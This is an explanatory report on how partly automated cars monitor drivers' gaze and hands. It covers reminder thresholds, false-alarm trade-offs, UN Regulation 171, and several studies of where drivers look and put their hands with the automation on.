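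That score is good, but it applies to Level 3 automation, where drivers may do something else until the car prompts them to take over. A driver who has put down a book and taken the wheel looks different from one who has not. In a partly automated car, the monitoring system has the harder task of distinguishing a driver who is supervising from one who is merely facing forward. Comparable public figures for the monitoring systems in cars on sale are difficult to find.

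### When a look away becomes a reminder

A label has to last for some time before the car reacts, because drivers must look away from the road ahead to check mirrors and signs. In a test-track experiment at Volvo Cars, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), the car first showed a silent reminder if a single look away lasted more than 3.4 seconds, or if the driver had looked mostly away over the past 12 seconds. It gave a stronger reminder and slowed gently if the driver looked away for more than 7 seconds or closed their eyes for more than 3.

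The second clock is there because people who are typing tend to look down for a couple of seconds, up for one and down again. Each look up restarts the first clock, but the second detects the pattern because they have looked away for 8 of the last 12 seconds.

A shorter threshold catches more inattention but also interrupts more drivers who are doing nothing wrong. Because most drivers are looking where they should most of the time, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor judges 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving, about 28 hours, and that the driver is dangerously inattentive in 100 of them. A sensitive setting catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. A cautious setting catches 80 and wrongly flags 99.

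| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reminders | 95 | 80 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Share of reminders that are false | 84% | 55% |
| Share of all stretches judged correctly | 95% | 98.8% |

The monitor's sensitive setting is 95% accurate, yet it gives a false alarm every three or four minutes. The cautious setting misses four times as many dangerous stretches, even though it is more accurate overall. An accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform on the road without the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the proportion of inattentive driving in the test.

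False alarms matter because drivers adapt to reminders and may stop taking them seriously. Victor and colleagues thought a threshold below 3.4 seconds would probably improve where drivers looked, but first wanted to know whether drivers would tolerate it. At Delft University of Technology, de Winter and colleagues tried reversing the roles in a simulator study with 91 participants. In some conditions, the person drove and the computer took control only when an eye tracker detected distraction. The researchers aimed to minimise noticeable false alarms and avoid announcing when the backup was available, so that drivers would neither distrust it nor rely on it.

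### Coding video by hand

Many studies of glances still depend on people to code video by hand. A coder steps through the recording, marks when the eyes leave the road, chooses where they went from a fixed list of areas, and marks when they return. Automatic systems also depend on this work, because developers train and test them on human labels.

The coders need rules for closed eyes and unclear gaze. Victor and colleagues counted closed eyes as eyes off the road. But if the eyes closed for less than 0.4 seconds, as in a blink, and the driver was looking at the same area before and after, they counted one unbroken glance. They did the same when the gaze was unclear for less than 0.3 seconds. Without such rules, every blink during a long glance would split it into two shorter ones, and the researchers would count too few long glances.

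Two people code the same sample independently to check that the labels do not depend on who did the coding. Simple percentage agreement can make the coding look more reliable than it is. Suppose two coders label 1,000 frames as "road" or "away". They agree on "road" in 860 frames and on "away" in 60. They disagree on the other 80, with each coder marking "away" in 40 frames where the other marks "road". Their agreement is 92%.

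But each coder chose "road" in 900 frames, so two people who labelled frames at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, the score used earlier for the ADAS-TO labels, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

Agreement between the coders is only moderate, and they disagree in the frames that matter most. At least one coder marked "away" in 140 frames, but the coders agreed on only 60 of those.

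Even perfect agreement would show only where the eyes were pointing. Drivers can look at something without taking it in, as in the collisions that investigators call "looked but failed to see". They can also notice brake lights at the edge of their vision while looking at the centre screen. People usually attend to what they look at, so gaze is good evidence of attention, but the exceptions include some of the most dangerous cases.

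### Eyes on the obstacle, hands on the wheel

The Volvo experiment tested what happens when monitoring succeeds and the driver looks at the road. The 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car round a test track, mostly at 70 km/h, using special software that steered almost perfectly. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a bend, 14 seconds before the participant's car reached the obstacle.

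In the first of three experiments, 30 people received short instructions and no reminders, and the car braked for an obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away at least once for more than eight seconds. The longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds, while the driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel. One participant was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other two experiments added reminders and removed the automatic braking. In the second, 16 people read a two-page manual on the car's limits, and a researcher in the back seat watched video of their faces and triggered the reminders. None of them looked away for more than eight seconds, but five still hit the bag. The instructions and the reminders changed together, so the comparison does not separate their effects on where the drivers looked.

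In the third experiment, Victor and colleagues gave 60 people half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half received reminders about their eyes only, and the rest received reminders about both their eyes and their hands.

| Experiment | Reminders | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Eyes | 16 | 5 |
| Third | Eyes | 30 | 7 |
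| Third | Eyes and hands | 30 | 9 |

In total, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed, and the paper reports that all of them had their eyes on the obstacle. Seven also had their hands on the wheel. Holding the wheel therefore did not guarantee a response, though groups of 30 are too small to show that it makes no difference.

The paper's detailed results suggest that gaze is a little more useful than that summary implies. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. A good gaze monitor might have identified some of the drivers at risk, but most of those who crashed did not look away in that time.

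Afterwards the drivers filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and the others at 3.8. Eleven of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. A driver in the second experiment was about to steer but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". No camera could have recorded that expectation. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers supervising a car need to understand that they must act, as well as look.

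The interviews also complicate this explanation. Six of the 16 said they had not noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved, and a seventh was unsure, although video showed their eyes pointing towards it when it first came into view. Perhaps they saw it, expected the car to cope and later forgot seeing it. Or they may never have noticed it, despite it being in plain view, because their attention was elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The paper favours the first account but does not rule out the second. The two call for different remedies, since better knowledge of the car's limits does not help a driver who has not noticed the obstacle.

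The answers are not wholly reliable either. The drivers rated their trust after the event, when having trusted the car was a convenient explanation for hitting something. Of the six people who steered in the first experiment, two did not know they had done so. Some participants also said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. They had good reason to think so, since there were two researchers in the car and no other traffic. The 28% is therefore a poor guide to how often drivers would crash on a public road. The experiment does show that a driver can satisfy both kinds of monitoring and still not intervene.

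### Reaction tasks and brain recordings

Researchers also have more direct ways to measure attention. In the Detection Response Task, an international standard, a small light near the eye or a vibrating pad on the skin comes on every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a button strapped to a finger. A press counts if it comes between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal. Drivers respond more slowly and miss more signals when their minds are busier.

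The task measures how much mental capacity a driver has left over, but not what the driver is thinking about. Someone who is daydreaming while the car steers may respond quickly because the daydream is undemanding. The task also gives a bored driver something to do every few seconds, which may relieve the monotony that researchers want to study. It also needs willing participants, and few people would press a button hundreds of times on the way to work.

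An electroencephalogram (EEG) requires no response from the driver. Electrodes on the scalp pick up voltages of a few millionths of a volt, produced by large groups of brain cells firing together, and software separates the signal into frequency bands. Alpha waves, at about 8 to 12 cycles a second, tend to strengthen when people relax or grow drowsy. Theta waves, at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, tend to strengthen over the front of the head during mental effort, but they also increase as people approach sleep. Researchers therefore compare each driver's readings with that driver's own baseline and interpret them alongside other measures.

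Blinks, jaw movements and head turns produce larger voltages than the brain does, so analysts have to remove or discard much of the recording. The method still works in a real car, as in an American study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, but it is better suited to hours of driving by a prepared volunteer than to years of driving by a customer. The Department for Transport recommends more research on whether drivers would accept having their physiological data collected, and wants regulations to address worries about its use, for instance in setting insurance premiums.

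### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The 2024 text of the UN rules for driver control assistance systems requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. For the eyes, the car must track at least the direction of the driver's gaze, and may use head position when it cannot determine the gaze or when head position reveals a problem sooner. The manufacturer specifies which areas are relevant to driving and when, but the dashboard and instrument panel do not count.

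Above 10 km/h, the rules set a deadline for each step. The times below run from when the driver first looks away or lets go of the wheel, and apply if the driver never responds.

| Step | Eyes away | Hands off |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or up to 10 s if the car can confirm that the eyes are on the road |
| Stronger request | 8 s | 15 to 20 s |
| Alert telling the driver to take control immediately | 13 s | No separate limit |
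| Car begins its response to an unavailable driver | 18 s | 25 to 30 s |

At 110 km/h a car covers about 150 metres in the first 5 seconds and 550 metres in 18. Manufacturers may act sooner or skip steps. Five seconds is lenient compared with the 3.4 seconds in the Volvo experiment.

A driver counts as attentive again only after looking at a relevant area for as long as the situation requires, and for at least 200 milliseconds. That is very little time to understand a traffic scene, so UNECE also requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look back. If the car begins its response to an unavailable driver more than once, it must prevent the driver from turning the system back on until the car is next started.

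When the driver has given no input for a prolonged period, the regulation requires the car to have a strategy for assessing whether the driver is still engaged, but it gives drowsiness checks only as an example. Its paragraphs on monitoring also set no maximum rate of misses or false alarms. Instead, manufacturers document their monitoring and demonstrate it to the approval authority.

Since the 2025 amendments, cars have been allowed to suspend hands-on requests on motorways. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, a 2026 proposal would extend this to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. These roads have a physical barrier between directions and no junctions or crossings at road level, but pedestrians and cyclists may be present. When a car does not ask for hands on the wheel, it relies mainly on the camera to check the driver. ETSC objects that a camera cannot detect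 a wandering mind, and UNECE accepts this limit. The Volvo results support the objection, but they give no reason to think that keeping hands on the wheel would solve the problem.

EU law separately requires driver monitoring in cars without partial automation. According to Rezaei and Azarmi, new vehicles needed drowsiness warnings from July 2024 and must have distraction warnings by July 2026.

### Asleep with the system on

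The United States does not apply the UN regulation, and it is disputed whether monitoring there detects even sleeping drivers. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transportation secretary about an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos appearing to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. According to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), he asked whether NHTSA had assessed Tesla's cabin camera and what findings would lead it to treat the monitoring as a safety defect. He requested answers by 30 September, but none had been widely reported by early December.

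Tesla has long maintained that its systems require a fully attentive driver. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) notes that Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to do more to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. NHTSA's current analysis of some 3.2 million Teslas examines whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time, rather than whether it keeps drivers attentive.

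The videos are good evidence that drivers fall asleep in these cars, but weaker evidence about how well the monitoring works. They do not include the system log, and Carscoops noted that it was unclear whether the car in one clip was running FSD or the older Autopilot. A few seconds of footage also do not show whether an alarm sounded just afterwards. Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring, and footage may not distinguish them from drivers the monitoring missed. Nobody knows how many hours of driving the 43 videos represent, or how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed.

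Drivers can report cases that no one recorded. In *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado* (Cowboy State Daily, 2026), Eric Secrist, a full-time Uber driver in Wyoming, said he had accidentally dozed off with FSD on during long drives home when he was tired. His account shows that this happens, and a survey could estimate how often, at least among drivers who know they fell asleep and are willing to admit it.

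Krishnamoorthi also objected to what happens when a car does detect drowsiness. WIRED had reported that a Tesla software update showed some drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". FSD may keep a dozing driver's car in its lane, but it needs supervision, and the message recommends it when the car has detected that the driver may be unfit to supervise.

Tesla's records could show more than any number of videos, because they can match the state of the automation with the reminders the car issued. Outsiders have limited access to such evidence. FSD already has an approval in Europe, ahead of the EU-wide vote, and *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported that Tesla had asked to keep the safety file supporting that approval sealed.

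## Where drivers look and put their hands with the system on

Several research groups have put cameras in partly automated cars, let people drive for a week or more, and coded where the drivers looked and where their hands were. The results conflict. When the system was on, drivers in one small study of Teslas looked away for longer, and drivers in another looked down more and let go of the wheel more. The largest study, done for NHTSA, found no clear change in how often drivers did something other than drive.

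### What the cameras recorded

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, had ten commuters drive a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy stretch of interstate, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. Overall, the drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances. The maximum time they spent looking away within a cluster of glances, such as the series of short looks down someone makes while typing, was also longer. Gaspar and Carney suggest that partial automation may make drivers more willing to take unusually long looks away.

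Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, filmed 16 people driving their own Teslas on free-flowing highways. They compared how drivers behaved around the moment they switched Autopilot on, during the steady driving that followed, and around the moment they switched it off. Immediately after drivers switched it on, glances down and towards the centre screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Both changes lasted until drivers were about to switch Autopilot off.

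Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but General Motors' Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways and uses a camera to check which way the driver's head is turned. For *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer lent 14 people in the Boston area a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise for a month each. The drivers covered 5,514 miles with it on, during which the system started 265 switch-offs for reasons such as roadworks or a sensor failure, each with an immediate request to take over. The researchers analysed the 187 in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds.

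Before these requests, drivers had no hands on the wheel 78% of the time. Hands-free drivers took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for drivers with at least one hand on the wheel. At 110 km/h a car covers about 18 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds, although Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver does.

Drivers also looked at the road less after the request, because many looked down at the instrument display, probably to find out what had happened. The conference paper and the later journal article (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023) give different figures for this shift, although both describe the same 187 events.

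| Version | Period averaged | Glances at the road | Glances at the instrument display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | 5 seconds each side of the request | 83% before, 68% after | 8% before, 27% after |
| Journal | 10 seconds each side of the request | 80% before, 69% after | 6% before, 24% after |

Drivers looked at the display mostly in the first six seconds after the request, so an average over ten seconds understates how much they looked at it in those six. The journal article's abstract gives another pair of figures for looking at the road, 91% before the request and 69% after, which are medians estimated by a statistical model. The median before the request is higher than the average because drivers looked away a great deal in a minority of cases, which pulls the average down.

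None of these figures comes from ordinary manual driving, so they cannot show whether Super Cruise made people look away more. Gershon and colleagues also report that drivers had both hands off the wheel more than 75% of the time Super Cruise was on. But they coded hand positions only around the switch-offs, and the seconds before a switch-off may not be typical.

NHTSA's study of 120 drivers in borrowed cars ran from September 2016 to December 2017. It used two cars of one model from each of Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo. The drivers covered 216,585 miles. The steering and speed functions were both active for 70,384 of those miles, which is 43% of the distance driven above 40 mph (64 km/h), the speed at which most of the steering functions became available.

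The Virginia Tech researchers coded randomly chosen 15-second clips with both functions, one or neither active. In every clip the driver could have used both, because the car was above the required speed and the lane markings were visible. Drivers were doing something besides driving, most often talking to a passenger, in about 60% of the clips with both functions on, 62% with one and 66% with neither. They may therefore have done other things slightly less often with the automation on, but after adjustment for the road, traffic, weather and driver, the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0506, against the usual cut-off of 0.05).

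When drivers were doing something besides driving, their eyes were off the road 13.2% of the time with both functions on and 11.7% with neither on, which was not a significant difference either (p = 0.11). Both hands were off the wheel in only 45 of the 1,295 clips with both functions on, though a single finger on the rim counted as holding the wheel.

| Study | Cars | Drivers | What it compares | With the system on |
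|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and Carney | Tesla Model S | 10, for a week | Autopilot on and off, on a commute | Longer glances |
| Morando and colleagues | Drivers' own Teslas | 16 | Before and after switching on or off | More looking down, more hands-free driving |
| Gershon and colleagues | Cadillac CT6 | 14, for a month | Before and after the car asks the driver to take over | Mostly hands-free before the request |
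| NHTSA | Five models | 120, for four weeks | Both functions, one or neither | No significant change |

The NHTSA data also confirm that hand sensors can miss hands that are on the wheel. The researchers examined 449 requests for the driver to intervene. In four of the five models, a request meant that the car had not detected hands on the wheel, and in the fifth, that the car was leaving its lane. In 331 cases, or 74%, the video showed at least one hand already on the wheel. Using these requests to measure hands-free driving would therefore have greatly overstated it.

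### Why manual driving is a poor yardstick

Drivers tend to switch the automation on in easier conditions. In the NHTSA study, the odds that a driver was using it were about twice as high on a controlled-access interstate as on a road through a business or industrial area. The odds were about half as high in rain as in clear weather, and somewhat lower when traffic left little room to manoeuvre.

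The apparent safety benefit of partial automation in the study came from comparing fast roads with slow ones. Drivers had 13 crashes and near-crashes in 70,340 miles with both functions on, or 0.18 per 1,000 miles, and 47 in 95,791 miles with neither on, or 0.49 per 1,000. The rate was more than 60% lower with automation, but 40 of the 47 happened below 40 mph, mostly where the automation could not be used. Above 40 mph, the rate without automation was 0.16 per 1,000 miles, slightly lower than with it.

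Glances raise the same problem. In *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, Morando found that where drivers look depends closely on whether they are following another car and how light it is, as well as on the automation. A driver on an empty motorway can safely look at the centre screen for longer than one in a queue, whether the driver or the car is steering. If people mostly use automation on empty motorways, anyone who simply compares glances with the system on and off will attribute to automation the longer glances that the empty road made possible.

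Trip length can mislead in the same way, by making it look as if automation causes drivers to talk more. The NHTSA drivers had at least one function on in 85% of the clips from their longest trips, compared with 71% from their shortest. They were also doing something besides driving in 78% of the clips from the longest trips, compared with 61% from the shortest, largely because they talked to passengers more often.

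Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded conditions, and only at the level of detail recorded. NHTSA's researchers adjusted for broad categories of traffic, but two clips in the same category may still differ in ways that affect whether a driver decides to look down.

Morando and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing the same driver on the same road a few seconds apart, when the traffic has barely changed. The need to check the display to see whether Autopilot has come on does not seem to explain the drivers' glances, because they looked down and towards the centre screen, and kept doing so long after any check would have been over.

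A harder objection is that drivers choose when to switch Autopilot on. Someone may switch it on because they want to answer a message. Glances away from the road would then increase around that time even if Autopilot had no effect on attention. How much Autopilot is to blame depends on what the driver would have done without it. It is the reason they look away if they would otherwise have waited until they stopped, but it may make them safer if they would have typed anyway.

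Researchers could settle this by telling drivers to switch the system on at random moments, but then the driving would no longer be natural. Gaspar and Carney partly addressed this by keeping to one stretch of road, which removed many of the differences between automated and manual driving, but the drivers still decided when to use Autopilot.

### Can the findings be reconciled?

Easier traffic explains at most part of the conflict. It could exaggerate the difference in a study that does not control for traffic, but it does not explain a change that occurs within seconds of switching the system on.

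The cars are a more promising explanation. Some of the steering functions in NHTSA's study kept the car in the centre of its lane, while others steered only as it approached a lane marking. The researchers write that drivers had to monitor all of them actively and intervene often. A driver has little opportunity to look away from the road when the car keeps drifting towards a lane marking. Only two of the ten cars were Teslas, and the report pools the results for all five models, so even a large effect among the Tesla drivers could have been diluted.

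A smaller part of the same project offers a rough check. Another 48 people each drove a Tesla alone for about four hours on a set motorway route, using the automation whenever they felt comfortable. When they were doing something besides driving, their eyes were off the road 20.8% of the time with both functions on and 15.6% with neither. This difference is larger than in the main study and in the direction expected from the other Tesla studies. But it is based on few clips, 190 with both functions on and 66 with neither, and it was also not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

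These drivers, like those in the main study, did fewer other things with the automation on, which offsets some of the extra looking away. Multiplying the share of clips with another activity by the eyes-off time in those clips gives a rough total:

| | Both functions on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|
| Main study | 0.60 × 13.2% = 7.9% | 0.66 × 11.7% = 7.7% |
| Long Tesla drives | 0.65 × 20.8% = 13.5% | 0.73 × 15.6% = 11.4% |

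In the main study, drivers spent about the same total time looking away during other activities whether the automation was on or off. In the Teslas, they may have spent somewhat more time looking away with it on.

The studies also used different kinds of drivers. NHTSA's were aged 25 to 54, had clean enough records to drive a state-owned vehicle, and were using a borrowed car full of cameras. According to the report, they were probably safer than average. Morando and colleagues filmed Tesla owners, who may have had much longer to grow comfortable with Autopilot. However, the Super Cruise drivers had also passed background and driving checks, and they readily took their hands off the wheel when the car allowed it, so being careful apparently doesn't stop drivers from letting go.

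Finally, the studies used the word "attention" for different measurements. NHTSA's main measure was whether the driver did anything besides drive during a clip. Using or checking the instrument panel or centre screen counted as another activity, although a supervising driver needs to look there to see whether the system is tracking the lane. The result also depends on the length of the clip. The researchers found another activity in 62% of all their 15-second clips, but in only 53% when they looked at just six seconds of each.

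Studies also define "off the road" differently. NHTSA counted mirrors and side windows as on the road, while Gershon and colleagues counted only the view through the windscreen. In the five seconds before a request to take over, the Super Cruise drivers looked away from the windscreen 17% of the time. Counting only glances at the instrument display, down or to the centre, which is closer to NHTSA's rule, gives 13%. Gershon and colleagues also left out glances they could not classify and any moments when the eyes stayed closed for longer than a blink, so their percentages cannot reveal drowsiness.

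The most important difference is between average and extreme behaviour. Gaspar and Carney found longer glances at the extreme, and these can lengthen with little effect on the average. NHTSA's random clips are good for estimating averages but poor for finding rare events. The 1,295 clips with both functions on total 5.4 hours, out of roughly a thousand hours that the drivers must have spent in that state. If drivers looked away for ten seconds once every ten hours, they would have done so about a hundred times in all, but the coders would probably not have captured even one of those looks from start to finish.

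The clips contain a hint of such behaviour. When drivers were doing nothing but driving, coders found eight looks at the instrument display that lasted more than two seconds with both functions on, one with a single function on and one with neither. Eight is a small number, and the drivers may have been checking the system, though their eyes were still off the road.

I think the findings conflict less than their summaries suggest.

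NHTSA's study is good evidence that careful drivers of the 2015 to 2017 models did not, on average, turn to other activities with the system on, but it is weak evidence about rare long looks away from the road and about cars that steer well enough to be left alone for minutes at a time.

Longer glances alone do not show that driving is more dangerous, because drivers may take them only at safe moments. Morando's group built a model that generates realistic sequences of glances to help researchers test the consequences (*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, 2021). They based it on 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off in no particular danger, so it describes routine driving better than emergencies.

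### The case that drivers stay vigilant

Fridman and colleagues, in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, argue for judging drivers by their "functional vigilance" rather than by counting their glances. Drivers have functional vigilance if they notice the signals that matter and judge well when to let Autopilot drive and when to take over. By this definition, a driver who reads a message on an empty, straight road and looks up before the bend would count as vigilant, despite the long glance away.

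Fridman and colleagues used data from the MIT naturalistic study, whose drivers covered 34.8% of their miles with Autopilot on. Among 18,928 Autopilot switch-offs, they found 8,729 "tricky situations", meaning ones that could in theory have led to a crash. Several people watched each one until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. They judged the driver to be functionally vigilant in every case.

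*MIT Study*, a reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot, breaks down a slightly different total of 8,682 cases. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of them and responded promptly in 4.5%. The other 4.9% fell into neither group, and there were no slow or missed responses.

A commenter there objected that nobody should believe a 0% figure without a margin of error. When a random sample of independent cases contains no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. With 8,729 cases, that is about 1 in 2,900, which would still be an impressive record.

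But the sample was not random. Like ADAS-TO, it contained only cases where Autopilot switched off, and a bigger sample would have the same gap. Suppose Autopilot drifts towards the wrong lane marking 1,000 times. In 950 cases the driver notices and takes over. In the other 50 the driver is looking at a phone, and the car finds its lane again a second later. Those 50 produce no switch-off, so the people coding the video see only the 950 good responses. The study would report that drivers missed 0% of the problems when they had missed 5%, and it would report the same figure if they had missed half.

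The result is still some evidence against frequent lapses with immediate consequences. A driver who misses a problem at first will sometimes notice it late and grab the wheel, which switches the system off. If these drivers had often been oblivious, some of the 8,729 switch-offs should have been late takeovers, and the coders found none. This reasoning assumes that the coders could recognise a late response, but their judgement was subjective and the drivers had avoided a crash in every case.

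The MIT study is much less informative about rare lapses. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) point to fatal collisions involving Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise in which neither the driver nor the system responded. The study's drivers covered about 112,500 miles with Autopilot on, far too few to expect even one fatal crash.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* raises a separate concern about who took part in the study, which recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article and discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, suspects that enthusiasts, some of them shareholders, would drive well because they were being filmed. People who borrowed MIT's cars had passed background checks and received more training than an ordinary buyer.

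A commenter in the Slashdot discussion who claimed to be one of the owners reported remembering the cameras and paying extra attention perhaps 1% of the time. NHTSA's report also cites earlier research in which drivers seemed to get used to cameras in less than an hour. Drivers changing their behaviour for the camera is therefore probably a smaller problem than recruitment, since enthusiasts may know Autopilot's weaknesses unusually well even when they forget they are being filmed.

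A fairer test would start with every stationary vehicle or faded lane marking that the car met with the automation on, instead of with the switch-offs, and use continuous recordings to check what the driver did each time. Wang and Zhou came closer to this by comparing approaches to a slower vehicle that ended in a switch-off with similar approaches, from the same drives, in which the automation stayed on. But their recordings do not show whether the drivers who left it on were watching.

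### What carries over to newer systems

Publication dates can make this research look more current than it is. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed new users for a month in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses eye-tracking and touchscreen records collected between February 2022 and February 2023 from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars.

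The Mercedes records show how researchers could study glances on a much larger scale, since the cars sent in the data themselves. The paper compares glances inside the car with lane centring on and off, in three bands of speed. But the records contain nothing about the drivers or their surroundings, so researchers can't separate the effect of lane centring from the effect of the roads where people use it. The paper attributes differences between its model and the real glances partly to traffic and pedestrians, which the model leaves out.

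Good data on where drivers look during hands-free driving in cities are even harder to find. The BATON recordings show the driver, but most were made with an add-on steering system rather than the car maker's own.

The older findings are most useful for hands-free driving on motorways, which the UN rules now allow. The results from Super Cruise drivers suggest that most people will take their hands off the wheel when allowed to, and will take a little longer to steer when prompted. They also suggest that a request to take over can draw drivers' eyes to the display just when they need to watch the road, so a poorly explained request could make the handover worse.

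In 140 of the 1,295 clips in the NHTSA study, drivers used both functions somewhere other than an interstate or divided highway. The researchers classed this as improper use, but car makers now design systems for city streets. The usual coding of glances may be too coarse there, because a driver who looks through the windscreen at a shop front counts as watching the road, even if a cyclist is approaching from the side.

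It is also unclear whether better automation will leave drivers as vigilant as Fridman and colleagues found them. According to the Slashdot summary, they suggest that drivers stayed vigilant because they had learned Autopilot's limits by using it, and because tricky situations came up often enough to stop them trusting it too much. The driver who commented there had learned, for example, that Autopilot performed badly just over the crest of a hill. Drivers would have fewer chances to learn such limits from a system that failed less often.

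## How drivers change over weeks of use

People trying partial automation for the first time have good reason to watch it closely, because they don't yet know how it handles bends or what its messages mean. Over the following weeks they learn what the car can do and when it will alert them. A study limited to each driver's first drive covers only beginners, who may supervise the car better or worse than they will a month later.

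Experience can make drivers more cautious or less. The Department for Transport describes a study in which people trusted a car less to cope with rain, darkness or a deer in the road after they had driven it, even though they had not met all of these on the drive. In another study, experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do another task with the system on as when driving manually, while newcomers tended to do less.

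Short experiments can also expose drivers to unusually many failures. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used automation that was programmed not to avoid some road users. These failures would keep most people alert, but a commuter may go weeks without seeing one. The paper lists the experiment's short duration as a limitation because it could not show how people adapt over days of use.

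Of the 59 studies in the Department for Transport's review, 30 took place in real driving, and only five of those were naturalistic. Many studies consisted of a single drive or a short exposure, too brief to show how drivers change over weeks, and often a researcher was present and drivers were told how to use the system. Real-world studies probably make up an even smaller share of the wider literature, because the reviewers gave them priority when choosing the 59 from 102 eligible papers.

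Samples were also often small, and the review found no reported power analyses, which calculate how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. So when a small study finds no change, readers can't tell whether drivers' behaviour stayed the same or the sample was too small to show a difference.

### Ten drivers in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, worked with MIT on one of the longer studies, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021). Ten volunteers, all commuters in the Boston area, each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They had about 90 minutes of training and then used the car as they would their own. Drivers are meant to keep at least one hand on the wheel when using Pilot Assist, the car's partial automation.

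The longer the drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With adaptive cruise control alone, they did these things about as often as in manual driving, or less. This suggests that steering support explains the increase, but few of the drivers used adaptive cruise control alone once they knew both systems.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten drivers again and counted more activities, including eating and grooming. The figures below cover motorway driving above 25 mph (40 km/h).

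| Share of driving time | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distracting task that uses eyes and hands | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Manipulating a phone | 1.3% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Both hands off the wheel | 0.5% | 6.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

In the first half of the trial, drivers spent a much smaller share of their time on distracting tasks with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. In the second half, the share with Pilot Assist on more than tripled, ending slightly above the manual figure, though that difference was not statistically significant. Overall, drivers seem to have been extra cautious about these tasks at first and then returned to their usual habits. Hands-free driving, however, became far more common than in manual driving.

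Some of the increase may also reflect who kept using the system. Suppose a cautious driver is distracted 2% of the time and a relaxed one 20%, and each uses the system for an hour in the first fortnight. The average is 11%. If the cautious driver then stops using it, the average rises to 20%, although neither driver's behaviour has changed. Reagan and colleagues think a similar effect probably exaggerated the original result, because some drivers tried Pilot Assist carefully and decided against it.

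### What "12 times as likely" means

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which announced the trial, quotes Reagan saying that drivers who had become used to Pilot Assist were "more than 12 times as likely" to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. However, the researchers' model estimates odds, which are easy to mistake for probabilities.

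The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A driver whose hands are off the wheel 20% of the time has odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. How an odds ratio of 12 translates into probabilities depends on how common the behaviour was to begin with:

| Share of time in manual driving | Share of time with the system on | Times as likely |
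|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 11.4 |
| 10% | 57% | 5.7 |
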